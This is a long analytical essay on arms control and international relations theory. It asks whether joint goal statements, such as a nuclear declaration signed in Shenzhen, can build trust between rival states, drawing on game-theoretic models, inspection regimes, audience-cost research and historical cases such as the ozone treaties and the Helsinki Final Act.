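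The effect of military stakes also depends on the rival's ability to retaliate. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) describes two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Expecting to live near each other for a long time doesn't help them cooperate, because whoever is shot can't punish the shooter. Deception is therefore much more dangerous to cooperation when it could destroy the victim than when the victim would survive to rearm.

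### When neither state is sure which game it is in

So far, both governments have known their own payoffs. In Acharya and Ramsay's model, neither government needs to be greedy, but both are slightly unsure whether offense has the advantage, which would put them in a prisoner's dilemma, or defense does, which would put them in a stag hunt.

In Acharya and Ramsay's first example, one state measures the balance exactly, and the other's measurement may be slightly too high or too low. If the error is at most 1 and readings above 0 indicate a stag hunt, a state with a reading of 3 thinks its rival's reading is equally likely to be anywhere from 2 to 4. With the payoffs of the original stag hunt, each state needs to be 67% sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same.

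A state with a reading below −1 is certain it is in a prisoner's dilemma, so it arms. If a state's reading is −0.7, its rival's reading is between −1.7 and 0.3, with a 35% chance of being below −1. A rival below −1 will arm, so the state can be at most 65% sure that its rival will not, and it arms too. Every state with a reading below −0.67 arms for the same reason.

States now have to worry about any rival with a reading below −0.67, because that rival will arm. A state with a reading of −0.4 sees a 37% chance that its rival is in this group, so it arms too. The cutoff for arming rises to −0.33, then to 0, and continues to rise by a third of a unit at each step.

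Arming eventually spreads to states with no reason to doubt the facts. A state with a reading of 3.5 is certain that it is in a stag hunt, that its rival is certain of this too, and that its rival knows that it is certain. But after 13 steps from −0.67, the cutoff has passed 3.5, and this state arms as well. More accurate measurement doesn't prevent this, because a smaller margin makes the steps smaller but doesn't stop them. If *w* is 24 instead of 4, each step covers 0.85 of the margin instead of 0.33.

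Acharya and Ramsay's main theorem extends this to a class of games that meet two conditions. First, a state with a low enough reading is certain it faces a prisoner's dilemma. Second, any state with a higher reading believes that the chance of its rival's reading being lower than its own is greater than one minus the trust threshold. In these games, the only equilibrium is for every state to arm, whatever its reading.

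Acharya and Ramsay present the chain of 13 layers of beliefs about a rival's beliefs as a metaphor for leaders' deep suspicions about each other, and no real government reasons through that many. They say their model fits the First World War better than the Second. In 1914 states were uncertain about military technology and the benefits of attacking, while in the 1930s Germany wanted to overturn the existing order. Their result is therefore a warning about what can happen between two states with no hostile aims, and they leave open how often real states are in that position.

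### What the model proves about talk

Acharya and Ramsay then let the states talk before they act. All three of their results on talk use the same premise as Aumann's objection, that a state wants its rival to hold back even when it plans to arm.

They write their other conditions in terms of *w* and *b*. The table converts these into the trust threshold that each result needs.

| Who talks | Information | Threshold needed | Result |
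|---|---|---|---|
| One or both states, with any messages | Readings come in whole steps and are either right or one step too high | Above 66%, and higher for most error rates | Every state arms |
| One state, with any finite list of messages | The first example, or a version where both readings are inexact | Above 50% | Every state arms |
| Both states, with two messages each | The first example | Above 87.5% | Both arm with probability 1 |

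The last result also holds when both readings are inexact, if *b* is low enough. "With probability 1" allows for odd cases in which states cooperate after one particular reading that has probability zero.

The result for two-sided talk is the closest to real diplomacy but also the most limited. It covers the version of the stag hunt where deception does more damage and the threshold is 92%, but not the original, where the threshold is 67%. If a statement doubles *b* in the version it covers, the threshold drops to 86% and the proof no longer applies. This doesn't show that talk would work at 86%, because Acharya and Ramsay say their condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. They also leave open whether talk could help if both sides had more than two messages.

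Baliga and Sjöström got a more hopeful result because the states in their model differ in how much they need to know what the rival will do, which gives some of them a reason to say "hawk." States in Acharya and Ramsay's model don't differ in this way. This difference matters for the first half of the nuclear maxim, that a nuclear war "cannot be won." A government whose studies showed that it could win by striking first would have a strong reason to sign a text saying this, because it would want its rival to believe the claim.

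### Whether a larger *b* would be an escape

The cutoff in the first example rises only if the trust threshold is above 50%, that is, if *w* is larger than *b*. The theorem would therefore not apply to a statement that raised *b* above *w*. Acharya and Ramsay give an example with *w* = 4 and *b* = 8, where both readings are inexact. In one equilibrium, every state with a reading above about 2.15 times the margin of error holds back.

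As in any stag hunt, mutual arming is still an equilibrium too, so cooperation becomes possible but not certain.

The change in *b*, the value of mutual restraint, also has to be large. In the original game, *b* would have to rise from 10 to more than 12, and when deception does more harm, it would have to rise to more than 32. A two-sentence declaration seems very unlikely to raise it that much, though a long period of beneficial cooperation might.

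If the two governments' thresholds differ, then by the same arithmetic the cutoff keeps rising as long as the thresholds add up to more than 100%. A statement that lowers one state's threshold from 67% to 40% is not enough if the other's stays at 67%, because they still add up to 107%. Each state also has to know that the other's threshold has fallen, which a signature alone doesn't prove.

In another exception that Acharya and Ramsay mention, talk can restore cooperation in some games if a state that plans to arm would prefer that its rival arm too. They consider this preference less plausible, and it is hard to think of a government that would have it. They also suspect that costly signals would often work where talk fails.

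### Power that shifts after the promise

Two governments may be unable to keep the peace even if they know each other's strength and motives perfectly. Fearon explains this as a commitment problem, in which it is hard to trust a promise that the other side will later have reason to break. One version concerns a state that is growing stronger. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) restates the argument in a simple model.

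Suppose two states share a territory worth 1 a year. If they fight now, each has a 50% chance of winning all of it, but the war permanently destroys 20% of its value. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 a year to each. Next year, one state's chance of winning will rise to 80%. That state can then demand 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 a year, which leaves the declining state with 0.36. If the declining state cares enough about the future, it attacks now.

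Both states would be better off with a permanent even split, which gives each 0.50. The rising state might sincerely promise this today, but it would have a reason to demand more next year. A shared goal statement doesn't solve this problem, because the declining state can fully believe it and still expect the rising state's demands to change.

Powell replies that only large and rapid shifts in power cause this breakdown. For very patient states, the rival's chance of winning has to rise by more than *d* / (1 − *d*), where *d* is the share of the territory's value that war destroys. (This *d* is not the one in Baliga and Sjöström's model.) If war destroys 10%, a shift of just over 11 percentage points is enough. If it destroys 20%, the shift has to exceed 25 points. If it destroys half or more, no shift is large enough. A government that believes a nuclear war would destroy most of what it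 is fighting over has no reason to start one to prevent a shift in power, and that belief is close to the nuclear maxim.

An arms limit can also prevent a shift in power that comes from new weapons, but not one that comes from faster economic growth. Agreements can cause shifts too, because a state that gives up a source of military strength has less to bargain with next time. Fearon found in a later model that states never fight over such concessions if each small concession changes the balance only slightly. This favors dividing restraint into small steps, although some capabilities may be hard to divide. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to a state close to building superintelligent AI and claims that commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

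### A rival that gains more

An agreement can leave both states better off and still worry the one that gains less, because its partner could use those gains against it in a later war. The political scientist Joseph Grieco made this argument about relative gains, or how much a state gains compared with its rival, in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988).

A small concern of this kind can change the game. Suppose each state in the original stag hunt adds a tenth of its lead to its payoff, or subtracts a tenth of its rival's lead. The payoffs for mutual restraint and mutual arming stay the same because neither state leads. Arming against a restrained rival gives a lead of 8, so its payoff rises from 8 to 8.8, while the payoff for being the only one unarmed falls from 0 to −0.8. The threshold rises from 67% to 80%. If the states count a quarter of the lead, the threshold reaches 100%.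 If they count more than a quarter, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, even though their weapons and budgets have not changed.

Robert Powell argued in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) that states' concern about a rival gaining more depends on whether they could profitably use force against each other. If war is too costly to be a real option, a rival's larger gain is less threatening, and cooperation becomes easier.

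Concern for relative gains can also lead states to sign agreements. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) lists advantage as one of three purposes of arms control, along with disarmament and stability, and argues that the Nixon administration combined several of these aims in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) points out that even a state that insists on superiority should want it at the lowest possible cost. Two states could in principle agree to keep a lopsided balance and both spend less. But they would have to agree on what the balance is and who should be ahead, and a shared goal statement usually avoids both subjects.

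### Inspections that reveal too much

Coe and Vaynman doubt that fear of cheating can explain why states so rarely limit their arms. A state can prove that it is complying by letting its rival inspect it, and with enough monitoring neither side has to trust the other. In the stag hunt where *w* is 24, if inspectors would catch nine in ten violations early enough for the victim to arm too, the expected *w* falls to 2.4 and the threshold falls from 92% to 55%. Doubling *b* lowered the threshold only to 86%.

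Inspectors may see more than the banned weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that a deal has to be transparent enough to expose cheating, but not so transparent that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal. When no level of monitoring meets both requirements, there is no deal. Their model implies that a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, if inspections revealed nothing else of military value.

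Iraq is their most striking case. It had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, but it continued to obstruct inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the security office that protected him. That office was also responsible for hiding the weapons programs, so inspectors had good reason to want access. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his resistance as evidence that he had weapons to hide. A joint declaration that Iraq should have no weapons of mass destruction would not have reduced his fear of a coup.

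Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build and spies could easily see them, so the naval treaties needed no inspections. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspections, partly because civilian factories could quickly switch to military production. Britain refused to be inspected, in part because inspectors would have discovered how low its stocks of war material were, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard."

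The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty shows how better-designed inspections can help. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere, at any time, but eventually decided it couldn't accept them on its own territory. In the second round it proposed access to a single production facility, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders also concluded that their military's objections had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence than with protecting Soviet power. The two governments signed the treaty in 1987.

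Coe and Vaynman suggest other remedies, including satellites that make inspections unnecessary and third-party monitors that report only whether a state is complying. Neither is certain to work. Satellites couldn't reliably follow the mobile launchers that carried INF missiles, and the CIA penetrated the UN inspection team in Iraq, which was meant to act as a third party. Coe and Vaynman also expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships, because cyber weapons are not large physical objects that look different from civilian ones.

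The arms races in their three settings account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries. That share measures spending, so it can't be used to estimate how often monitoring was the decisive obstacle to agreement. Still, the cases make it hard to argue that only insincerity prevents agreement.

A change in beliefs might still help by making a monitored deal worth trying. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, argues that states sign nothing when they are sure a rival will cheat, but may risk a deal with intrusive monitoring once they are unsure. She attributes such changes to political upheaval in the rival state, such as the arrival of new Soviet leaders before the INF Treaty. If a shared goal statement could create the same doubt, it would only have to get the two sides to negotiate seriously over inspections, not raise trust above 92%.

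### Enemies with one interest in common

In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin argued that enemies can cooperate without becoming friends. They wrote that the relationship with potential enemies is "not one of pure conflict and opposition" (quoted on the blog Arms Control Wonk, 2019). Two states can disagree about territory, ideology and who should lead the world, and still both want to avoid a war that neither intends, spend less on preparing for war, and limit the damage if it comes.

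This makes the content of a shared goal more important than its breadth. Signatories to "A nuclear war must never be fought" need to agree only on that outcome and can leave their other disputes unresolved. The goal also need not be disarmament. *The Future of Arms Control*, an article from the same period, says it isn't clear that arms control must reduce the level of armament. Two enemies might both be safer with more weapons that could survive a first strike, because neither would then have to fire early.

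Schelling and Halperin's argument is strongest when mutual disaster is the main danger, because a worse arms race or war lowers *w*. It is weaker when one side could win by deception. Fearon's gunslingers both want to avoid a gunfight, but each still has a reason to shoot the other in the back. A shared interest therefore makes cooperation worth attempting, but states may still need inspections, or weapons that can survive an attack, to make it safe.

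The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US research organization, rejects the more hopeful view. It mocks American academics who write as if hostile opponents were willing to limit weapons those opponents consider critical to their political goals. It adds that Washington often hesitates to confront violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If this is right, a shared goal statement could do harm by giving officials another process to protect.

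The historical record doesn't support rejecting arms control outright. Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, some between active adversaries, although her count also includes limits that winners imposed on losers. But the institute's claim is harder to refute because it covers only weapons that a hostile state considers critical. The INF Treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles, for example, but a skeptic could say that by 1987 the Soviet leadership no longer considered them critical.

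## How a stated goal can become a standard that is costly to abandon

In the models so far, a statement is a message that governments send once, just before they act. Real declarations stay on the record, and judges, opposition parties and foreign critics can quote them years after the leaders who signed them have left office. So even if a declaration revealed nothing about intentions when it was signed, it could still raise *b*, the loss from arming against a restrained rival, if breaking with it later brought penalties.

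### Goals without rules

*Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (Krasner, 1982) gives the standard definition of a regime as a set of principles, norms, rules and decision procedures around which states' expectations converge in one area. In this definition, principles are beliefs about facts, causes and what is right. Norms are general standards of behavior that give states rights and obligations. Rules are specific requirements and prohibitions, and decision procedures are the usual ways of making and carrying out collective choices.

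A shared goal statement mostly supplies principles. The nuclear maxim combines a factual belief with a belief about what is right. Its second half, "must never be fought," is close to a norm, but it does not specify what each government owes the others. The maxim contains no rule, since it does not require anyone to remove a warhead. The dialogue the three leaders announced in Shenzhen might become a procedure if they hold it regularly.

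Krasner thought that principles and norms define a regime. Governments can change the rules and keep the same regime, but if they abandon the principles, they have either a new regime or none. His example is the protection of diplomats. Spies who pose as diplomats and agents who bug embassies weaken that regime, but because they act in secret, they don't challenge its principles. Groups backed by the Iranian government did challenge them when they seized American diplomats. By the same reasoning, a government that announces it could win a nuclear war does more damage to the maxim that such a war cannot be won than one that quietly builds more missiles.

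Conduct that matches a goal doesn't prove that a regime exists. In the Korean War, both sides avoided bombing certain enemy sanctuaries, but Jervis, whom Krasner cites, doesn't count this as a regime because each side was only following its short-term interest. A regime has to keep a state restrained for at least a while after restraint no longer serves its short-term interest.

### What power, interests and knowledge predict

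Theorists disagree about whether international regimes ever make a stated goal costly to abandon. In *Integrating theories of international regimes*, Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger (2000) sort these theorists into three schools by whether they think power, interests or knowledge drives cooperation.

Scholars who emphasize power expect a statement to last only as long as the balance of forces behind it. Susan Strange, the sharpest critic in the volume Krasner edited, wrote that regimes are "only too easily upset" when bargaining power or perceived interests change. On her view, the Shenzhen declaration records what three governments wanted in November 2026 and would have no influence once they wanted something else. Other realists allow for a delay. Krasner suggested that regimes may lag behind changes in their underlying causes (*Regimes and the limits of realism*, 1982), and Hasenclever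 and colleagues describe a "hegemonic afterglow" in which habit and fear of instability preserve a regime for a time after its most powerful backer declines.

In interest-based theories, states care about their own gains and often fail to cooperate because they can't rely on each other's promises. Regimes help by making conduct visible and tying today's dealings to future ones. How much a stated goal can do alone depends on the problem. Arthur Stein pointed out in the same volume that once everyone agrees to drive on the right, little more is needed. In a prisoner's dilemma, governments have to build arrangements that guide their decisions, so a goal matters mainly if it leads to inspections or regular meetings.

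The knowledge-based school, or cognitivism, has a weak and a strong form. Weak cognitivists argue that governments are often unsure about cause and effect, and that experts who reduce this uncertainty can change policy. Strong cognitivists think that governments also ask what is appropriate for a state in their position, and that officials may adopt a norm as a tool and later come to regard it as an obligation. The strong form is the only account in which a government could sign on to a goal insincerely and end up wanting it.

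Hasenclever and colleagues judge that each school has considerable evidence, but none has enough to settle the debate in its favor. The disagreement is easier to assess one mechanism at a time.

### Shared expert understanding

Peter Haas (1992), in *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination*, studied networks of professionals who share a policy aim, standards of evidence and beliefs about cause and effect. Officials who face a technical problem turn to them for advice. If members of one network advise several governments, those governments may come to define the problem in the same way.

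*The Emergence of Cooperation* (Emanuel Adler, 1992) applies this to nuclear weapons. Around 1960, Schelling and other American strategists and scientists argued for weapons that could survive a first strike. The Kennedy administration adopted much of their thinking, and it reached Soviet scientists and officials partly through unofficial meetings such as the Pugwash conferences. This thinking implied that missile defenses could be dangerous because they threatened the other side's ability to retaliate, an idea that was hard to accept. When US defense secretary Robert McNamara put it to Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin in 1967, Kosygin replied that defense was moral. In 1972, the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted those defenses.

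This is the common-values channel from the first section, in which both sides learn about the same fact. But here the shared understanding came before the joint text and took more than ten years of argument. A declaration skips that work if it announces a conclusion that one side's experts have not reached. The United States had also begun building its own missile defense by then, so Soviet leaders may instead have agreed to the treaty to stop a race they expected to lose. Adler's account explains why limits on defenses came to look sensible, but it does not show that the Soviet Union would otherwise have refused them.

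### A reputation for honesty

Cheap talk, meaning claims that carry no direct penalty, can also be credible when diplomats have something to lose in later conversations. *The Might of the Pen* (Sartori 2002) models an endless series of disputes in which states make such claims. A state caught bluffing finds it harder to communicate in the near future, and so harder to get what it wants. States are often tempted to bluff, but they often tell the truth so that they can still use diplomacy in the next dispute.

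Suppose a government would gain 2 by signing a statement and secretly breaking it, and would lose 5 in later disputes if others caught it. It does better to keep its word if the chance of being caught is above 40%. Inspectors might well have that much chance of detecting a breach of a numerical limit on warheads, but hardly of detecting a breach of the nuclear maxim. If the deception gained the government 20, as it might when it decides a war, the government would break its word even if it were certain to be caught.

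Scholars also dispute whether reputations form in the way this requires. Mercer, in *Reputation and international politics*, studied crises before the First World War and concluded that a reputation is not worth fighting for. He drew on a finding from psychology that people tend to attribute behavior they dislike to character and behavior they like to circumstances. If that also holds for promises, a government will attribute a rival's restraint to weakness or lack of money, but will treat a breach as proof of the rival's character. *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) reports contrary statistical evidence that a state's past actions are closely connected to whether it later becomes involved in new disputes. However, both works are mainly about a reputation for standing firm, which a state can have without being known for telling the truth.

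### Punishment by voters

Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, argued that domestic audiences punish leaders who back down after a public threat, which makes their threats believable. The same punishment could hold a leader to a shared goal. In the first section, an audience cost of 1 lowered the trust threshold by 10 percentage points. But in the stag hunt where deception does grave harm (*w* = 24), the same cost lowers the threshold only from 92% to 89%. For a government with 60% trust to hold back, the audience cost would have to be 14.

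*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) provided the first direct evidence that voters impose such costs. Tomz asked Americans to imagine that a country had invaded its neighbor. Some read that the president stayed out from the start, and others that the president threatened to push the invaders back and then did nothing. The invasion succeeded in both versions. Disapproval of the president's handling of the situation was 33% in the first group and 49% in the second, so the empty threat raised disapproval by 16 percentage points. The increase was larger when the president had escalated further before backing down.

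Later researchers have questioned what this difference measures. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, point out that some people punish a president for threatening force at all, whether or not he follows through. A pledge of restraint would not provoke those people, so only the cost of inconsistency is relevant to it. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs* goes further and attributes most of the measured cost to perceived incompetence, because people dislike leaders who fail to get results. On that account, a leader who broke a pledge of restraint and gained an advantage might look competent. The Duck of Minerva post *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), by one of the researchers behind the incompetence finding, concludes that earlier studies overestimated audience costs.

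Leaders do seem to lose some public support when they break promises of restraint. Americans also turn against a president who promises to stay out of a conflict and then enters it, though less than against one who backs down from a threat. In *Promises or Policies*, Chaudoin (2012) asked whether people care about consistency or about the policy itself. In his experiment on a broken trade agreement, people with firm views on trade hardly reacted to the breach, while those without them reacted more. If arms policy works the same way, voters who want a weapon will forgive a leader who breaks a promise not to build it. Bearce and Cook (2015) described the experimental evidence on whether citizens punish broken commitments as "somewhat mixed."

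A leader may abandon a stated goal despite serious political damage if keeping to it would be worse. In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Trager noted that Tomz had not compared the political damage from backing down with the damage from going to war. A leader deciding whether to match a rival's secret weapons program faces a similar comparison, and voters would probably punish military defeat far more than a broken declaration.

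The basic result does not seem to be limited to Americans. *The Generalizability of IR Experiments beyond the United States* reports broadly similar results when the audience-cost experiment and three others were rerun in seven democracies. The reruns did not cover Russia or China. Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, argue that audience costs need a free press, since the public otherwise can't reliably learn whether a leader's policy has failed. Jessica Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, had already countered this kind of argument by pointing out that in many autocracies, party or military elites can punish the leader. But a rival has to be able to see that they would, and elites who want superiority have no reason to punish a leader for seeking it. Of the three Shenzhen signatories, only the United States gives much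 reason to expect a penalty from voters.

### Informal texts as a first step

If a goal is so easy to break, governments need some other reason to set one. In *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?*, Charles Lipson (1991) argued that informal agreements are quicker to conclude, attract less attention, need no ratification and are easier to revise when circumstances change. He also made clear that others can rely on them less.

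In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal (2000) classified agreements by how strongly they oblige states, how precise they are, and how far they delegate interpretation and enforcement to a third party. Soft law is weak on at least one of these dimensions. It lets governments start cooperating before they understand the problem or trust each other enough to be bound, and they can turn it into hard law later. Abbott and Snidal added that soft law is often preferable in its own right, so an agreement that never becomes hard law has not necessarily failed.

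A shared goal is at the soft end of all three dimensions. It can be a first step if it makes the next one more likely, for instance by creating meetings where someone has to report progress. Whether shared goals usually do this is an empirical question.

### Three goals that came before rules

The most successful case is ozone. In March 1985, governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. It was a binding treaty, but its substance was close to a shared goal statement. The parties agreed to protect the ozone layer and cooperate on research, but set no limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals depleting the layer. Negotiators had failed to agree on such limits, and settled for a resolution to keep working toward a protocol by 1987. They met that date with the Montreal Protocol, in which industrial countries agreed to halve their use of CFCs by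 the end of the century. In 1990, the parties tightened this to a complete phaseout.

The Vienna goal helped at least by keeping negotiators at the table, but other things also changed in those two years. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in May 1985, and DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, came out in favor of international limits in 1986. The protocol also created incentives that a vague goal lacks. It restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which made joining more attractive as more countries joined. It gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and the parties later added a fund to help pay their costs. Hasenclever and colleagues see such special treatment as a way for regimes to ease fears that others will gain more.

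In *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good*, James Murdoch and Todd Sandler (1997) suggested that governments may already have been prepared to make the cuts in CFC emissions that the Montreal Protocol required. By the end of the 1980s, many countries had cut emissions by more than the protocol yet required, in a pattern that fitted what each would have chosen by itself. This explanation applies to the early cuts and is less persuasive for the later phaseout in poorer countries, which the protocol's Multilateral Fund helped to finance.

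Climate policy also began with a goal. In 1992, governments agreed to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate, without defining what counted as dangerous. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, they committed to hold warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Each country sets its own emissions target, and no one can force it to meet that target. The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projects 2.8°C of warming this century under current policies, which is down from 3 to 3.5°C when governments adopted the agreement but still far above the goal. Solar panels and batteries also became much cheaper in that decade, so only an unknown share of the drop is due to the agreement.

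Courts have nonetheless made the goal harder to ignore by turning an aspiration into a standard in lawsuits. In the Urgenda case, the Dutch Supreme Court in 2019 upheld an order that the Netherlands cut emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The judges relied on human rights law, but they took the figure from scientific assessments of what a 2°C goal required of rich countries. Governments had repeatedly endorsed those assessments at climate conferences. In 2025 the International Court of Justice, in an advisory opinion, treated 1.5°C as the primary temperature goal of the Paris Agreement and held that states do not have unlimited discretion over their targets. The United States, however, has left the Paris Agreement twice, most recently in January 2026. How hard it is for a country to abandon a goal depends heavily on whether its own judges and voters will hold it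 to that goal.

The Sustainable Development Goals are the clearest test of the three because states have no legal duty to meet them. In 2015 all 193 UN members adopted 17 goals and 169 targets for 2030, on subjects from hunger to oceans. *Scientific evidence on the political impact of the Sustainable Development Goals* (Biermann et al., 2022) assessed more than 3,000 studies and found that the goals had mainly changed how governments and organizations talk about development. It found few new laws or shifts in spending that could be traced to the goals.

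Later findings give little reason to revise this. Maya Bogers and colleagues (2022) examined links among 276 international organizations and found that they had become more divided into separate issue areas since the Sustainable Development Goals took effect, although the goals were meant to bring them together. The UN's own *Sustainable Development Goals Report 2025* found that only 35% of the targets it could assess were on track or making moderate progress, and that 18% had fallen below their 2015 level. In 2023 Biermann and several colleagues proposed reforms, including making some of the goals legally binding.

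Many of the development goals' 169 targets are numerical, so a lack of precision can't explain the difference between them and the ozone agreement. The ozone negotiators had a narrower problem and only a handful of large producers to deal with. They also had substitutes within reach and a penalty for countries that stayed out. A goal seems to get governments to the next meeting fairly reliably, but what they do there depends much more on whether the rules they could adopt are in their interest.

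### Helsinki

The Helsinki Final Act shows how a statement can create problems for a government that never meant to honor all of it. The United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and almost every European state signed this political text in August 1975, but expressly denied it the status of a treaty. To get the West to accept Europe's postwar borders, Soviet leaders agreed to a passage on respect for human rights. Some in the Politburo worried about the passage, and foreign minister Andrei Gromyko reportedly reassured them that "we are masters in our own house."

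Soviet newspapers printed the full text of the Helsinki Final Act. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and other dissidents founded the Moscow Helsinki Group to report on whether the government was complying with it. Similar groups followed elsewhere, and in January 1977 Czechoslovak dissidents cited the Final Act in Charter 77. The signatories had also agreed to hold follow-up meetings, so Western delegates could raise individual cases at each one, beginning in Belgrade in 1977.

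For about ten years, this did not make Soviet leaders behave better. They sentenced Orlov to seven years in a labor camp, and by 1982 they had imprisoned or exiled so many members that the Moscow group dissolved itself. In *The Helsinki Effect*, Daniel Thomas (2001) argues that the Final Act nevertheless strengthened dissidents, kept human rights on the diplomatic agenda and contributed to the end of communist rule. Economic failure and Mikhail Gorbachev's choices could also explain that outcome, and it is hard to say how much the Final Act added to them.

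The case does show that an unenforceable promise can burden its signers in ways they did not expect. This was possible because the text was published, people inside the country cared enough to risk prison for it, and meetings were scheduled. Arms control rarely has such committed domestic supporters, because few citizens can see what is inside a weapons laboratory, whereas dissidents could see that the police had arrested a friend.

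### Governments that would have done it anyway

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made the main objection to all such evidence in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). Other scholars had observed that states usually comply with treaties even without enforcement. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied that states mostly sign treaties that ask little of them. They measured an agreement's depth by how far it moves a state from what it would have done without it. States have more to gain by cheating on a deep agreement, so it needs stronger punishment. High compliance with shallow agreements, of which a goal without rules is about the shallowest kind, therefore gives no reason to expect compliance with deep ones.

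The selection effect can also make a declaration seem to influence governments when it does not. In a hypothetical group of 100 governments, 60 would refrain from building a weapon whatever happened and 40 would build it. A declaration changes no government's mind, but the 60 are more likely to sign it.

| | Would hold back anyway | Would arm anyway | Share holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 50 | 5 | 91% |
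| Do not sign | 10 | 35 | 22% |

An observer who compared the two rows would credit the declaration with a difference of 69 percentage points, when its true effect is zero.

Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) founding agreement may be an example. It forbids restrictions on payments for current international transactions, and members can formally accept it. Beth Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, found that governments that accepted it were less likely to impose restrictions afterward, and attributed this partly to their concern for their reputations. Jana von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, pointed out that the IMF encouraged governments to remove restrictions before they accepted. When she used a statistical model to account for which governments chose to accept, most of the apparent effect disappeared. Simmons and Daniel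 Hopkins replied the same year. They compared countries that had accepted with similar countries that had not, and still found an effect.

The two sides disagreed about a legal obligation with a clear test of compliance, decades of data, and many countries that had accepted it and many that had not. Shared goal statements have none of these advantages. If every state signs, as with the development goals, there are no non-signatories to compare them with. A statement signed by only three states provides too few cases, and their leaders chose when to sign it.

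A signature can still be useful evidence to a rival when selection explains the signers' restraint. In the table, a government that sees another sign should raise its estimate of the chance that the other will show restraint from 60% to 91%, even though signing changed no government's behavior. A text can therefore build trust without constraining anyone, but only if governments that plan to arm tend to refuse to sign it. The earlier sections gave reasons to think these governments would sign a joint text if doing so had no downside.

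Soviet leaders were not preparing to tolerate dissent when they signed the Helsinki Final Act, so selection cannot explain the trouble the text caused them. But they did not comply for a decade, so the strongest case against selection is one in which the government was willing to accept that trouble.

### Why security is harder

In a 1982 essay, Jervis argued that security regimes are harder to build than economic ones because security is often competitive, mistakes can be disastrous, and a state has trouble knowing how much security it has or needs. Krasner summarizes Jervis's conditions for a security regime: states have to accept the status quo, war has to be costly, and the effects of cooperation have to spill over into other areas. A regime also cannot form if one major power thinks it can best secure itself by expanding.

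Jervis identified one clearly successful security regime, the Concert of Europe, in which the great powers moderated their demands after 1815 because they expected the others to do the same. After more than twenty years of war, they did not need a declaration to convince them that another war would be terrible. Security regimes with wider membership have appeared since. Hasenclever and colleagues point to the nuclear nonproliferation regime, in which international inspectors check members' compliance.

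The mechanisms in this section work slowly, which is a weakness in military affairs. Dutch judges took years to rule against their government, but the world could survive the emissions in the meantime. A country that cheated on CFCs did little harm before others noticed. A state that loses a war because it trusted a declaration may be unable to damage the deceiving state's reputation afterward, and voters in the deceiving state may welcome the victory rather than punish their leaders.

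Slow pressure is more likely to work where a single breach does little damage. In a minor part of the Final Act, the signatories agreed to give each other 21 days' notice of military maneuvers involving more than 25,000 troops. In Stockholm in 1986, they lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops, doubled the notice to 42 days, and accepted on-site inspections that the host could not refuse. Gorbachev had taken power the year before, so the agreement may have come when it did because the Soviet government was already more willing to cooperate. But the negotiators also had a working practice to build on. States had been able to start it when trust was much lower because a government that announced a maneuver and got no announcement in return lost almost nothing.

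## What experiments show about communication and common goals

In a laboratory, researchers can decide at random who can exchange messages, which removes the selection effect that makes real declarations hard to judge. But the players are usually students, and most can lose only a few dollars.

### An arms race game with and without talk

The closest test of costless talk between potential rivals in an arms race is in Khan's (2017) doctoral thesis, *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict*. Khan had 160 students at the University of Birmingham play a version of Baliga and Sjöström's arms race game. Each student played once with an anonymous partner and chose between "Option X" (arming) and "Option Y" (holding back). The instructions did not mention weapons. Each student earned £7 if both held back, but a student who held back while the partner armed earned £1.50.

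A computer gave each student a private cost of arming. Khan's payoffs imply these trust thresholds:

| Type of student | Share | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10% | None, because arming always pays more |
| Fairly aggressive | 40% | 98% |
| Normal | 50% | 33% in one version, 50% in the other |

Half of the students could chat freely by computer for three minutes before choosing whether to arm. Of these 80 students, 6 armed (7.5%), compared with 48 of the 80 who couldn't chat (60%).

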